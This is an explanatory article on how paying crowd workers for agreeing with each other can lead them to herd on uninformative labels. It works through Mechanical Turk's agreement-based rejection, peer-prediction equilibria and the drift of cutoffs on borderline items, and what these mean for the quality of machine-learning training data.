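# Herding on uninformative answers in crowd labelling, and what it means for machine-learning training data

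## Why are workers who label data judged by whether they agree?

Crowd labelling is the practice of paying many people, usually strangers working online, to answer questions about data, such as whether a comment is toxic, what a photograph shows, or which of two chatbot replies is better. Machine-learning systems learn from these answers, and developers test finished systems against them. Often nobody has a list of correct answers, so the people running a project check whether the workers agree with one another. This check can fail because of herding, which here means that workers who do well by matching settle on an answer they can all predict, such as the most common label, instead of the answer they would reach by examining the item. Their labels then agree but carry little or no information about the data.

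### From one comment to a training set

A company that wants to train a filter for toxic comments needs examples that people have already judged. The company, known as the "requester", posts thousands of comments from news articles on a crowdsourcing platform, with a price and some conditions. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, describes how this worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, then the platform researchers used most. Workers chose from the tasks open to them and were paid once the requester approved the result. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers signed up, according to Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. Amazon shut it on 30 September 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

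The comment goes to several workers. Amazon's Ground Truth, a labelling service now open only to existing customers, by default asks three people to classify a text or an image, and five to draw boxes around objects. Software then merges their answers into one label, and the filter learns only from that label. Amazon's *Annotation consolidation* describes the merged label as "a probabilistic estimate of what the true label should be".

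Vaughan writes that labels are noisy because workers are imperfect and some have little motivation to try hard. Requesters pay several people to label the same item because a majority vote can correct ordinary mistakes. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%, and a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. All of that gain comes from the independence. If the three workers make the same mistakes on the same comments, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and the requester has paid for two extra labels that add no accuracy.

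The most common way to merge answers is a plain majority vote. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Most of the publications that resolved disagreements used a majority vote, and only three datasets reported a probabilistic method. Some requesters keep paying for more votes until agreement passes a set margin, which Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing*, call a widely adopted heuristic.

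Most of the probabilistic methods descend from a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene. According to Vaughan, the algorithm starts from the majority vote, scores each worker as though the current labels were correct, uses those scores to re-estimate the labels, and repeats. In its basic form, it never uses answers known to be correct. The "quality" it reports for each worker therefore measures how predictably that worker's answers relate to everyone else's.

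### Why nobody has the answers

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a requester who already knew the right answer for every item would not need labels. A requester can still have a partial answer key, made of gold questions whose answers are known in advance and which are mixed in with the other items. Someone with the right expertise has to write these questions, and someone has to keep them current. *Consensus-based annotation*, part of the documentation for the labelling tool CVAT, gives an example in which the trusted portion covers 3% of the dataset. It also recommends building that portion by having three or five people label each item and combining the results, which makes the answer key itself depend on agreement.

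Other questions may have no single right answer. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a research competition on how similar stories are to one another, had no answer key. It reports at least two annotations for each of 1,237 sets of three stories, with two annotators agreeing on 831. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.33. The organisers still estimated that almost 92% of the labels based on two matching answers were correct, assuming that all items were equally hard and that annotators were interchangeable.

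For a yes-or-no question, this type of estimate relies on the fact that two workers who are each right with probability *p* and err independently agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If they agree 68% of the time and are better than chance, *p* is 0.8, and a matching pair is right with probability 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. But if two workers both answer "no" every time, they always agree, so the formula gives *p* = 1, as if every label were correct. Chance-corrected measures such as alpha don't count that agreement as reliability, but they give a perfect score to two workers who both go by the length of the comment. The SemEval annotators agreed on about two thirds of the items, so they were plainly not all giving one answer, but their estimated accuracy would have been higher if they had been.

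Agreement is an attractive measure because, as Harvey and colleagues note, anyone can calculate it for any labelling task that has more than one answer per item, even when the true answers are unavailable. Teams take the majority answer as a "silver label" and use it where a gold one is missing. But agreement measures reliability (whether another worker would give the same answer), and the requester wants validity (whether the answer is right). Workers who share a misunderstanding can agree on a wrong answer. Klie and colleagues explain that validity requires reliability but reliability does not establish validity, and that projects fall back on stand-ins because nobody can measure validity directly.

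*The Consensus Trap* (2026) describes a separate problem with merging answers to subjective questions, which is that it erases nuance. A minority view disappears even though nobody made a mistake. This can happen when every worker answers sincerely, whereas herding happens when workers stop answering sincerely because agreement is rewarded.

### What a requester can do to a worker who disagrees

Requesters use agreement to combine labels, to decide which workers to keep, and to decide whom to pay. When they only combine labels, a worker who marks a comment toxic when two others find it harmless is outvoted but faces no other consequence. Decisions about keeping and paying affect the worker, and platforms have made it easy for requesters to base these on agreement too. *How to check Tolokers*, a guide that the crowdsourcing platform Toloka last updated in March 2023, offers a majority-vote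 rule to requesters who cannot keep supplying tasks with known answers. If three of five people choose the same answer, Toloka treats it as correct. The guide then advises requesters to use each worker's share of matching answers to assign skill levels, control access to tasks and set rewards.

Mechanical Turk had a rule of this sort that ran automatically. In its reference manual for programmers, Amazon (2024) describes a policy named SimplePlurality, which a requester could attach to a task when creating it. The software compared the workers' answers question by question and looked for one that enough of them shared. Each worker then received a Worker Agreement Score, the percentage of questions on which their answer matched the agreed one, leaving out questions with no agreed answer. The requester could set one score at or above which the platform approved the work and another below which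 it rejected the work, with no person looking at either. If agreement on the task as a whole was too low, the platform could also call in more workers. Amazon's own example has three workers and four questions:

| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
| C | large | large | large | large |
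| D | Furry | fur | furr | none |
| Worker Agreement Score | 100% | 66% | 66% | |

Suppose the requester had set the rejection line at 70. Workers 2 and 3 would have lost their pay for the whole task, over one word each. If the coat really was green, Worker 3 alone had the colour right and the platform would have rejected the work all the same. (Question D has no agreed answer because the software matched text exactly, so "fur" and "Furry" counted as a disagreement.)

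A rejection cost the worker the payment and, more seriously, lowered their approval rating, as Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig explain in advice to researchers who recruited on the platform. Requesters used that rating to decide who could take their tasks. Vaughan gives the example of requiring an approval rate above 97%, which a worker with 100 finished tasks no longer meets after a third rejection. Approval rates also counted towards the Masters Qualification, a status that opened further work, according to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers. Kauffman, who took up the work after a serious illness, was one of many workers who relied on it as a full-time job and so needed this access to make a living.

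So workers had a reason to match each other as long as they suspected that disagreement might count against them, even if no requester advertised a bonus for matching. They could not rule this out, because Amazon did not show them whether a review policy applied to a task. Amazon did tell them that a requester could reject an answer they believed was wrong. A requester without an answer key has to base that belief on their own reading of the item or on the other workers' answers.

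A manual can't show how often requesters rejected people this way, but some of the documentation suggests restraint. None of the three worked examples that Amazon published for its review policies enables rejection by agreement. In the one about screening photographs, approval depends on five pictures with known answers, and agreement is used only to choose the answers for the other fifteen. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* advised requesters to reject only workers who had clearly made no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise an honest misreading. It also observed that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". This matters for incentives because people who guard a rating will think about what endangers it, even if the danger is rare.

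Agreement among workers is decent evidence of correctness as long as each of them is trying to be correct. But Della Penna and Reid (2012) point out in *Crowd & Prejudice* that when a requester drops or refuses to pay workers who disagree with the rest, workers have a reason to seek agreement whatever they believe the true label to be. Their agreement is then weaker evidence that the label is correct.

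### The terms of the problem

Game theorists, who study how people act when their results depend on what others do, distinguish between a worker's signal and label. The signal is what the worker learns about an item by examining it. It may be wrong, because a worker can read a sarcastic comment carefully and still take it for praise. The label is what the worker then reports, and it doesn't have to match the signal.

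An uninformative answer is a label that is statistically independent of the true answer, so knowing the label doesn't change the odds of what the true answer is. Della Penna and Reid express this as zero mutual information between the two. An uninformative answer can still be correct. If 90% of comments are harmless, a worker who marks every comment harmless is right 90% of the time, but these labels don't help the requester tell which comments are harmful.

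Output agreement is the simplest way to pay workers for matching reports. In the notation of *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a worker who reports *r* receives a fixed sum *C* if another worker's report on the same item is also *r*, and zero otherwise. The expected payment is *C* multiplied by the probability that the other worker reports *r*. The truth affects this payment only if the other worker's report depends on it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such schemes "disguised guessing games" and traces them to the ESP game, in which two strangers scored points by typing the same word for a picture. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) notes that the rule remains popular because it is simple. However, workers who all coordinate on one report each receive the maximum payment. Mechanical Turk's plurality policy was a similar but rougher rule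 that compared each worker with the group, then approved or rejected a whole task.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no worker gains by changing their own strategy alone. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium in a country where everybody else does it. The same payment rule can have both a truthful equilibrium, in which workers examine the items and report what they see, and an uninformative one, in which their reports do not depend on the signals the requester wants.

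### Herding, cascades, collusion and shared mistakes

Economists already used the word "herding" for information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices because those choices look like evidence. People would have reason to do this even if nobody rewarded them for matching. Della Penna and Reid use an example to distinguish this from herding on uninformative answers. A professor has teaching assistants grade an exam. In one arrangement, each assistant grades a single question, in turn, and can see the marks already on the paper. The assistant on question five sees four high marks, guesses that this answer is good too, and doesn't read it.

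In the other arrangement, the assistants grade whole exams at the same time without seeing each other's marks. If they expect a reward for agreeing, and each thinks the others may favour neat handwriting, each has a motive to favour it too. This herding for reward relies on a shared cue, the handwriting, which everyone can easily see but which doesn't show whether the answer is right.

A worker can herd even when they know the correct answer. Della Penna and Reid also imagine a translation task in which people commonly assume that a foreign word means whatever it sounds like. One such word is the Spanish *embarazada*, which means "pregnant" but sounds like "embarrassed". If a bilingual worker expects the consensus to be "embarrassed" and wants to keep receiving translation work, that is the safer answer to give, and the requester gains nothing from the worker's knowledge of Spanish.

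Workers can collude only if they communicate, either by agreeing on an answer beforehand or by one passing answers to the rest. Amazon's rules forbade workers to share a task or their answer with anyone but the requester. The rule had a purpose, since the research that Vaughan surveys found that crowdworkers are part of a rich communication network. But a ban on talking doesn't prevent herding, because each worker can work out alone what the others are likely to answer.

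The remaining case is an honest mistake that many workers share. According to Harvey and colleagues, annotators may misinterpret the concept in the same way, bring the same flawed assumptions, or read an ambiguous instruction alike. If the guidelines describe toxicity as "rude language", careful workers who examine each item and report what they see may all mark friendly swearing as toxic.

These cases can look identical in the finished dataset, with high agreement on bad labels, but they need different remedies. Hiding earlier answers stops a cascade. Clearer guidelines can correct a common misreading. Removing the reward for matching takes away the motive for herding and for most collusion, but it doesn't correct honest mistakes.

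## Why can it be stable for everyone to give an uninformative answer?

Suppose a requester wants workers to label photographs of pets as "cat" or "dog". Half the photographs show cats and half show dogs. A worker who examines a photograph names the right animal 80% of the time, and workers make mistakes independently. The requester has no answer key and uses output agreement, paying a worker 1 for each label that matches the label of a randomly chosen second worker. To keep the example simple, examining a photograph takes no effort.

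### What honesty and herding pay

When everyone examines the photographs and reports what they see, two workers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Honesty is an equilibrium because a worker who sees a dog has a 68% chance of matching by saying "dog" and a 32% chance by saying "cat", so lying would cut their expected pay by more than half.

Now suppose everyone says "cat" to every photograph. All the labels match, so each worker earns 1 every time. A worker who starts examining the photographs and reporting what they see will still match the others on the half or so that show cats, but will earn nothing on the rest. Their average pay drops from 1 to about 0.5, however easy the dogs are to recognize.

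Herding workers don't have to repeat one label. They could all say "cat" when the background of the photograph is light and "dog" when it is dark, even though the background has nothing to do with the animal. They would again match 100% of the time. A lone honest worker among them would match only 50% of the time, because the animal and the background agree only by chance. If half the photographs have a light background, the average pay per photograph is:

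| What the worker does | Others are honest | Others always say "cat" | Others go by the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always says "cat" | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Goes by the background | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In every column, the worker earns the most by doing what the others do, so all three patterns are equilibria, and the honest one pays the least.

The requester, who sees only the labels, would probably be pleased if the workers switched from honesty to herding, because agreement would rise from 68% to 100%. But accuracy would fall from 80% to 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and taking a majority vote wouldn't help. The requester would also pay 47% more per label.

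*Learning to Incentivize* (2016) notes in favour of output agreement that it can elicit truthful answers "at an equilibrium" when most of the crowd hold the correct answer. That is true of the pet photographs, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain that these are hard to avoid because the software can reward workers for coordination but not for accuracy. If nobody else's report depends on what they privately saw, a worker has no reason to let their own report depend on it.

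*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* proves that, when there are two labels, giving the same label every time is always an equilibrium under output agreement, whatever the workers observe. If everyone else is certain to say "cat", then "cat" is certain to match. Better workers would not solve this, because even workers who never made a mistake would earn no more by all being honest than by all saying "cat", and none could earn more by being the only one to switch.

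A few honest workers don't change the calculation much either. Suppose one in ten of the other workers is honest and the rest always say "cat". A worker who sees a dog still has a 0.93 chance of matching another worker by saying "cat" (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.32), and a 0.07 chance by saying "dog" (0.1 × 0.68).

### Workers can be stuck in herding that pays badly

Herding can be stable even when it doesn't pay workers more, although the pet example might suggest otherwise. An equilibrium only requires that no worker would gain by being the only one to leave it, and this can be true even when all the workers would be better off if they left together.

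*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) gives an example about restaurant reviews. The restaurant satisfies some fixed share of its customers. Nobody knows the share, but everyone believes it lies between 40% and 80%, with every value in that range equally likely. A satisfied diner should then put the probability that another diner is satisfied at 62%. A dissatisfied diner should put it at 57%, still more than half.

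Output agreement would fail here because honesty isn't an equilibrium. The dissatisfied diner expects most other people to report that they were satisfied, so they do better by reporting the same. Output agreement supports honesty only if workers' beliefs are what *Peer Truth Serum* calls "self-dominating", meaning that whatever a worker observes, they think another worker is most likely to have observed the same thing.

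Kong and colleagues instead use a rule from peer prediction, the family of payment rules that score one person's report against other people's. This rule treats each report as a forecast. If a diner reports being satisfied, the software enters a forecast on their behalf that another diner will report the same with probability 62%. If they report being dissatisfied, it enters 57%. It then pays according to how accurate the forecast was, using a formula that gives the highest expected score to a person's real belief. The payments to a diner are:

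| | Other diner reports "satisfied" | Other diner reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Diner reports "satisfied" | 0.715 | 0.226 |
| Diner reports "dissatisfied" | 0.624 | 0.358 |

Honest reporting is now an equilibrium, and each diner earns about 0.52 on average when everyone is honest. If everyone reports "satisfied" regardless of their meal, each earns 0.715, and a diner who switches alone earns 0.624. If everyone reports "dissatisfied", each earns only 0.358, about 30% less than with honest reporting. This is still stable, because a diner who switches alone earns 0.226.

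Kong and colleagues prove that when there are two possible signals and people's signals are positively correlated, rules of this kind always have between seven and nine equilibria. In two of these, one for each possible answer, everyone gives the same answer whatever their signal. In most of the others, people partly randomise their reports.

### Workers who want to look informed

Many requesters run an algorithm that estimates which workers are reliable and then stop hiring the others, rather than paying for matching answers. Della Penna and Reid analyse this situation and credit a 2011 blog post by Paul Mineiro, *Formalized herd mentality*, with the idea that algorithms for learning without trusted answers can be seen as models of herding.

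In their model, some workers are informed and others are not. Each item has a true label *Y*. Every worker receives a "prejudice" *U*, and informed workers also receive an informative signal *I*. The model has three conditions:

- The mutual information between *Y* and *U* is zero, so the prejudice is uninformative.
- The mutual information between *Y* and *I* is greater than zero, so the informed workers do know something.
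- The distributions *P*(*Y*) and *P*(*U*) differ, so the prejudice produces the labels in different proportions from the truth.

Everyone knows *P*(*Y*), how common each true label is. An uninformed worker can either report the prejudice or draw a label at random from *P*(*Y*). An informed worker can do either of these or report their signal truthfully. The requester's algorithm uses all the reports to list the workers it classes as informed and truthful. Every worker, informed or not, wants to be on the list because listed workers keep getting work.

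Della Penna and Reid consider every algorithm that succeeds under favourable conditions, by which they mean that most workers are informed and truthful and the uninformed ones guess at random. An algorithm only has to be right about a worker more than half the time to succeed, because a small advantage becomes near certainty over many items. As far as they knew, every algorithm proposed for this purpose met this standard.

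They find three equilibria. In the first, informed workers are truthful, uninformed workers guess at random, and the algorithm mostly works. In the second, everyone guesses at random. No worker can gain by changing strategy alone, but this equilibrium is fragile. If two workers start reporting the prejudice, everyone else has a reason to join them, and if two informed workers start telling the truth, the other informed workers have a reason to do the same. In the third, everyone reports the prejudice, including the workers who know the right answer, because this gives them the best chance of agreeing with the others.

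The algorithms assume that agreement indicates correctness. Della Penna and Reid argue that a requester who uses such an algorithm makes this assumption false by giving workers a reason to agree. This is their reply to the objection that the result is obvious because any statistical model misleads when its assumptions are false.

### Two projects with identical labels

Della Penna and Reid argue that no algorithm in the class they study can succeed in every equilibrium if it uses only the workers' reports.

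Two versions of the pet project illustrate their argument. In the honest version, all the workers examine the animals, and each is right 80% of the time. In the herding version, they ignore the animals and go by the background, which each of them misjudges 20% of the time because some backgrounds are greyish. Light backgrounds are as common as cats. The two versions then produce labels with the same statistics on every measure the requester could compute, including how often "cat" appears and how often any two workers agree, which is 68% of the time.

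An algorithm that is given the same labels for both projects has to return the same list, so it either wrongly approves the workers in the herding project or wrongly rejects those in the honest one. More workers, more photographs or better statistics can't help, because the projects differ in their photographs and the algorithm is given only the labels.

The argument as Della Penna and Reid give it has a gap. They assume that the requester knows how common each true label is, but they also require the prejudice to produce labels in different proportions from the true ones. A requester who knew that 90% of the photographs showed cats, but received "cat" labels for only 60% of them, would have good reason to be suspicious. The pet example avoids this problem because light backgrounds and cats are equally common. The argument works best in such cases, but Della Penna and Reid's own conditions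 exclude them.

*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an algorithm that fails in this way. The algorithm estimates each worker's accuracy by comparing the workers' labels. If every worker gives the same answer to all *M* tasks, it estimates each worker's accuracy at (*M* + 2)/(*M* + 3), or about 99% for a batch of 100. Its designers knew about this and added a check that sets the workers' scores to zero when their answers are this uniform. But the check would also zero the scores of flawless workers whose batch happened to contain only cats, and it would miss workers who all labelled images by their background.

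Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that if a payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium in every project, it also makes swapping the labels an equilibrium. Suppose all the workers examine the photographs carefully but write "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog. They match exactly as often as honest workers do. For a general payment rule, Kong and Schoenebeck pair each project with a mirror image in which the signals have traded places. Workers who swap labels in the mirror image submit the same reports as honest workers in the original project and have the same beliefs about each other's reports, so they receive the same pay. Therefore, if honesty pays more than swapping in one project, swapping pays more than honesty in its mirror image.

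This result applies to any payment rule that doesn't use advance knowledge of how likely the different signals are. It is weak evidence about herding, though, because swapped labels still contain all the information, and a few known answers would be enough to correct them. Kong and Schoenebeck regard swapping as unnatural and risky because it would take extreme coordination.

### Does everyone need to have the same prejudice?

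Della Penna and Reid's argument works only if reporting the prejudice is an equilibrium. In their formal model, however, each worker's prejudice is a separate random draw, so one worker may draw "cat" and the next "dog" for the same photograph.

Suppose that 90% of the photographs show cats, so *P*(*Y*) = (0.9, 0.1), and that the prejudice comes up "cat" 60% of the time, so *P*(*U*) = (0.6, 0.4). Everyone else reports their prejudice, and a worker wants to match a random colleague. The chances of a match are:

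| What the worker does | Separate prejudices | One shared prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the prejudice | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Guesses at random from *P*(*Y*) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Examines the photograph and is honest | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With separate draws, reporting the prejudice is the worst of the three options. It matches with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while guessing from *P*(*Y*) matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The honest worker, who says "cat" 74% of the time, also matches more often than a worker who reports the prejudice. So under this simple matching rule, the equilibrium that Della Penna and Reid describe doesn't exist.

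A worker can't learn anything about a colleague's draw from their own, so the only useful thing they can do is say "cat" more often, because that is the colleague's likelier answer. Reporting a separate prejudice can still beat guessing if the prejudice favours the same answer as the truth, at least as strongly. If the prejudice came up "cat" 95% of the time, reporting it would match the colleague's answer with probability 0.905, against 0.86 for guessing.

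This calculation doesn't cover every algorithm in Della Penna and Reid's class, because some do more than compare pairs of workers. But they justify the equilibrium by saying that reporting the prejudice maximises a worker's chance of matching the others, and that is not true in general with separate draws.

Separate draws also undermine the comparison between two projects. Workers with separate prejudices would match only 52% of the time, the rate expected by chance for people who say "cat" 60% of the time. Honest workers would match 68% of the time, so a requester could tell the two groups apart just by counting matches.

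Both problems disappear if the workers share the prejudice. Workers who report it then always match each other, and every alternative does much worse. Partial sharing is enough. If two workers have the same draw on some fraction of the photographs and separate draws on the rest, then with these numbers, reporting the prejudice is the best possible strategy when that fraction exceeds one sixth.

In Della Penna and Reid's own examples, everyone sees the same cue. Every teaching assistant sees the neat handwriting on the exam, and *embarazada* sounds like "embarrassed" to every English speaker. They also compare their prejudice to the "extrinsic random variables" of economic theory, which are events that don't directly affect anyone's interests but that people use to coordinate. So they probably had a shared cue in mind, and the separate draws are probably a flaw in how they wrote the model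 down. Their conclusion is correct if the model uses a shared cue, as the examples do.

The translation example also departs from the model because its cue carries some information about the truth. Spanish words often mean what they sound like to an English speaker (*animal* is one), so a translator who goes by sound will be right much of the time. Translators still have a motive to herd on a word like *embarazada*.

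### The same argument with a shared cue

Gao and colleagues include the shared cue in their model. Each worker can obtain a high-quality signal, which takes effort, and a low-quality signal, which is free. In the simplest version, the low-quality signal is unrelated to the truth and identical for every worker. Their main example is students grading each other's essays, where a grader can notice the length or the grammatical mistakes at a glance.

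They then ask whether any payment rule can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium everyone prefers. They consider rules that use only the workers' reports, apply to any group of three or more, and don't require the requester to know in advance how the signals are distributed. Almost all peer-prediction rules in the literature fit this description.

The proof works by swapping the two signals. Suppose a rule can get workers to report either of two kinds of signal truthfully, and the first kind pays at least as well as the second. If the first is the cue and the second is the signal the requester wants, workers earn at least as much by herding on the cue as by reporting honestly. The rule can't prevent this because the reports don't show which signal the workers are reporting.

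The result is stronger when examining the items takes effort, because it can then hold even if the cue and the wanted signal have exactly the same statistical pattern. For example, if workers misjudge the background of a pet photograph as often as they misjudge the animal, labelling by either one pays 0.68 per photograph. But if the effort of examining the animal is equivalent to losing 0.10 in pay, and judging the background takes no effort, honest work is worth only 0.58, and every worker is better off when they all go by the background.

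These theorems prove that such a project exists for every rule of this type, but not that such projects are common. In a particular project, the workers may have no cue that they all read the same way, or answering from the cue may pay less than answering truthfully. As Gao and colleagues put it, honesty pays best only if the wanted signal "happens" to pay enough, and a requester who doesn't know how the signals are distributed can't tell whether it does. A payment rule that discounts chance agreement deals with workers who always say "cat", but the theorems still apply to it. Both Gao and colleagues and Della Penna and Reid conclude that the requester needs some trusted answers from outside the crowd.

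In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) say that output agreement elicits common knowledge rather than truth. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The translator's problem is that they know what *embarazada* means but can't be sure that the other workers do, while everyone can be confident that everyone else has noticed that it sounds like "embarrassed". Careful labelling produces the same kind of private knowledge, which a worker can safely report only if they trust that others have looked as carefully.

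### Which equilibrium will workers choose?

Since there are several equilibria, it remains unclear which one a real group of workers would end up in. Della Penna and Reid conjecture that, with equal numbers of informed and uninformed workers, the outcome depends on the entropy of the prejudice and of the informed workers' signals. The group would be more likely to settle on reporting whichever has lower entropy.

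Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. A label that is always "cat" has an entropy of zero, and one that is "cat" half the time has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two labels. Under the conjecture, workers with a prejudice for always saying "cat" would therefore abandon honest labelling of the pet photographs, where the two answers are equally common. This is plausible because a more predictable answer is easier to match.

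But entropy only measures how often each label occurs, and the earlier calculation shows that it also matters whether workers give the same item the same label. If half the photographs have light backgrounds, labels based on the background have an entropy of one bit, the same as honest labels, so the conjecture favours neither. Yet if all workers can read the background perfectly, their background labels match 100% of the time, compared with 68% for honest labels.

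The conjecture can even predict the wrong equilibrium if workers prefer the better-paid one. In the example with 90% cats, the informed workers' signals have an entropy of 0.83 bits and the prejudice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the conjecture predicts honest answers. But if the workers share the prejudice, answering according to it pays 1 per photograph, while answering honestly pays 0.68. A better version of the conjecture would probably compare how well workers can predict each other's answer to each item.

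Della Penna and Reid did not test the conjecture, and they called for experiments on whether these equilibria occur at all. In *Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes model a population that gradually learns which strategies pay, rather than assuming that workers calculate an equilibrium in advance. They judge a payment rule by how many of the possible starting points lead the population to honesty.

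## Under what conditions do honest workers drift into herding?

Suppose all the workers on a labelling project start out honest, as the instructions ask, and the requester pays by output agreement. Whether they stay honest depends on how common each label is, how clear-cut the items are, how much effort examining them takes, and what the workers learn from their pay.

### Rare labels

The pet photographs were half cats and half dogs, but many projects look for something much less common. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 comments are abusive. A worker who reads a comment labels it correctly 80% of the time, whether it is abusive or harmless. The worker earns 1 if this label matches the one given by a second worker, who is honest.

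The first worker recognises 80 of the 100 abusive comments but also mistakes 180 of the 900 harmless ones for abuse, so 260 comments look abusive to them. The second worker will see abuse in 64 of the 80 that are abusive and 36 of the 180 that are harmless, or 100 in total. When a comment looks abusive, the first worker therefore has a 38% chance (100/260) of matching the second worker by calling it abusive and a 62% chance by calling it harmless.

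"Harmless" is also the better answer for comments that look harmless, where it matches 78% of the time. A worker who calls everything harmless raises their average pay from 0.68 to 0.74 per comment, even while everyone else is honest. With the pet photographs, a worker had a reason to herd only if they expected enough others to do so. Here, as with the restaurant reviews, honesty isn't an equilibrium, so a worker who considers the odds has a reason to herd even if nobody else does. Each worker who switches makes "abusive" less likely to match, and once all the others have switched, a report of abuse never earns anything.

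Workers would agree perfectly and accuracy would rise from 80% to 90%, but a requester who wanted to train an abuse filter would have no examples labelled as abuse.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *p* be the probability that a worker classifies an item correctly, and *q* the share of items for which the rare label is true. An honest colleague is more likely to repeat a correct observation than a mistaken one, so a worker who sees the rare label should report it only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. That requires *qp* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *q* > 1 − *p*, so the rare label has to be more common than the workers' mistakes. Workers who are right 80% of the time can report a rare label honestly if it applies to more than a fifth of the items. If only one comment in a hundred is abusive, they would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

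When the condition fails, a worker who says "harmless" about a comment that looks abusive may still be honest. Only 31% of the comments that look abusive to them really are, so "harmless" is also their best guess at the truth. These answers still hurt the requester, who could otherwise combine what several workers see. Three workers will all see abuse in about 51 of the 100 abusive comments and in about 7 of the 900 harmless ones, so a comment that looks abusive to all three is abusive with probability 88%. No single worker has evidence that strong, and output agreement gives them no reason to report what they see.

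This can happen even when a label isn't rare, as long as workers seldom think it applies. In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, the two kinds of item are equally common, but workers recognise the first kind only 40% of the time and mistake the second kind for it 10% of the time. When one worker thinks an item is the first kind, the chance that a colleague agrees is only 34%. Abuse that relies on sarcasm or coded language might follow the same pattern.

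In the example of the 1,000 comments, honesty fails mainly because workers mistake too many harmless comments for abuse. If they still caught 80% of the abuse but misread fewer than about 6% of harmless comments, instead of 20%, honesty would be an equilibrium again. Clear guidelines could therefore help. Honesty could also be easier to sustain when the abuse is obvious, since a worker who reads a death threat can be confident that a colleague will also call it abusive. In the calculation, every comment had the same 80% chance of being read correctly, but real comments range from obvious to doubtful, and workers would first have a reason to change their answers on the doubtful ones.

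### Borderline items

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* analyses this situation by giving each worker a graded impression of an item, which they must turn into one of two labels. A worker might have a precise sense of how good an essay is but be able to report only "high" or "low". In the paper's main example, the impression is a number with two parts, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One part comes from the item and is shared by all workers, and the other is the worker's own error. The requester announces a cutoff and asks workers to report "high" whenever their impression is above it.

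Suppose the cutoff is 0.1 and a worker's impression is 0.11. The worker should answer "high" under the instructions. But half of the variation in impressions is personal error, so the worker's best guess at a colleague's impression is half their own, or 0.055, which is below the cutoff. The chance that the colleague says "high" is just over 48%, so "low" is slightly more likely to match the colleague's label.

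Workers whose impressions are close to the cutoff have a reason to misreport, but a requester who checked only the two labels would not notice. When one worker's impression is above the cutoff, the chance that a colleague's is also above it is about 64%. When it is below, the chance that the colleague's is also below is about 69%. Honesty appears to be an equilibrium because both figures are well over half, but they are averages over all workers on the same side of the cutoff.

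If that worker and others like them start saying "low", the cutoff that people really use moves up. Workers slightly above the new cutoff then face the same calculation. In this example, the best reply to any cutoff is a cutoff twice as high, because a worker needs an impression of 0.2 before they expect a colleague to be at 0.1. If one worker in ten adopts the best reply at each step, the paper's formula for the average cutoff gives:

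| Steps | Cutoff in use | Share of "high" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.26 | 43% |
| 20 | 0.67 | 32% |
| 30 | 1.74 | 11% |
| 40 | 4.53 | under 0.1% |

The drift is hard to notice at first and then fast. It ends with everyone saying "low" to everything, although no worker decided to ignore the items. If the requester had set the cutoff slightly below 0, the workers would have drifted towards saying "high" to everything. A requester would normally want to reserve a category such as abuse for a minority of comments, so the cutoff is above the middle and workers drift towards never reporting it.

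The general condition depends on *G*(τ), the probability that a colleague's impression is at or below τ when the worker's own impression is exactly τ. A cutoff τ can be an equilibrium only if *G*(τ) = 1/2, so that a worker exactly at the cutoff has no reason to prefer either label. If *G*(τ) is above 1/2, workers at the cutoff do better by saying "low" and the cutoff rises, while if it is below 1/2, the cutoff falls. With bell curves, *G* equals 1/2 only at 0, so the requester can't choose where to set the cutoff. The equilibrium at 0 is also unstable, because *G* increases as the cutoff rises, and a small move in either direction therefore gives workers a reason to move further the same way.

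This model makes several strong assumptions. Workers know what cutoff the others are using, or can estimate it from published results. At each step, a small random share of them switch to the best reply. The model then treats the mixture of old and new cutoffs as if everyone used the average, which the paper acknowledges isn't strictly correct. Workers also respond to any advantage, however small. The model is better evidence for the direction of drift than for its speed, since it doesn't specify how long a step takes.

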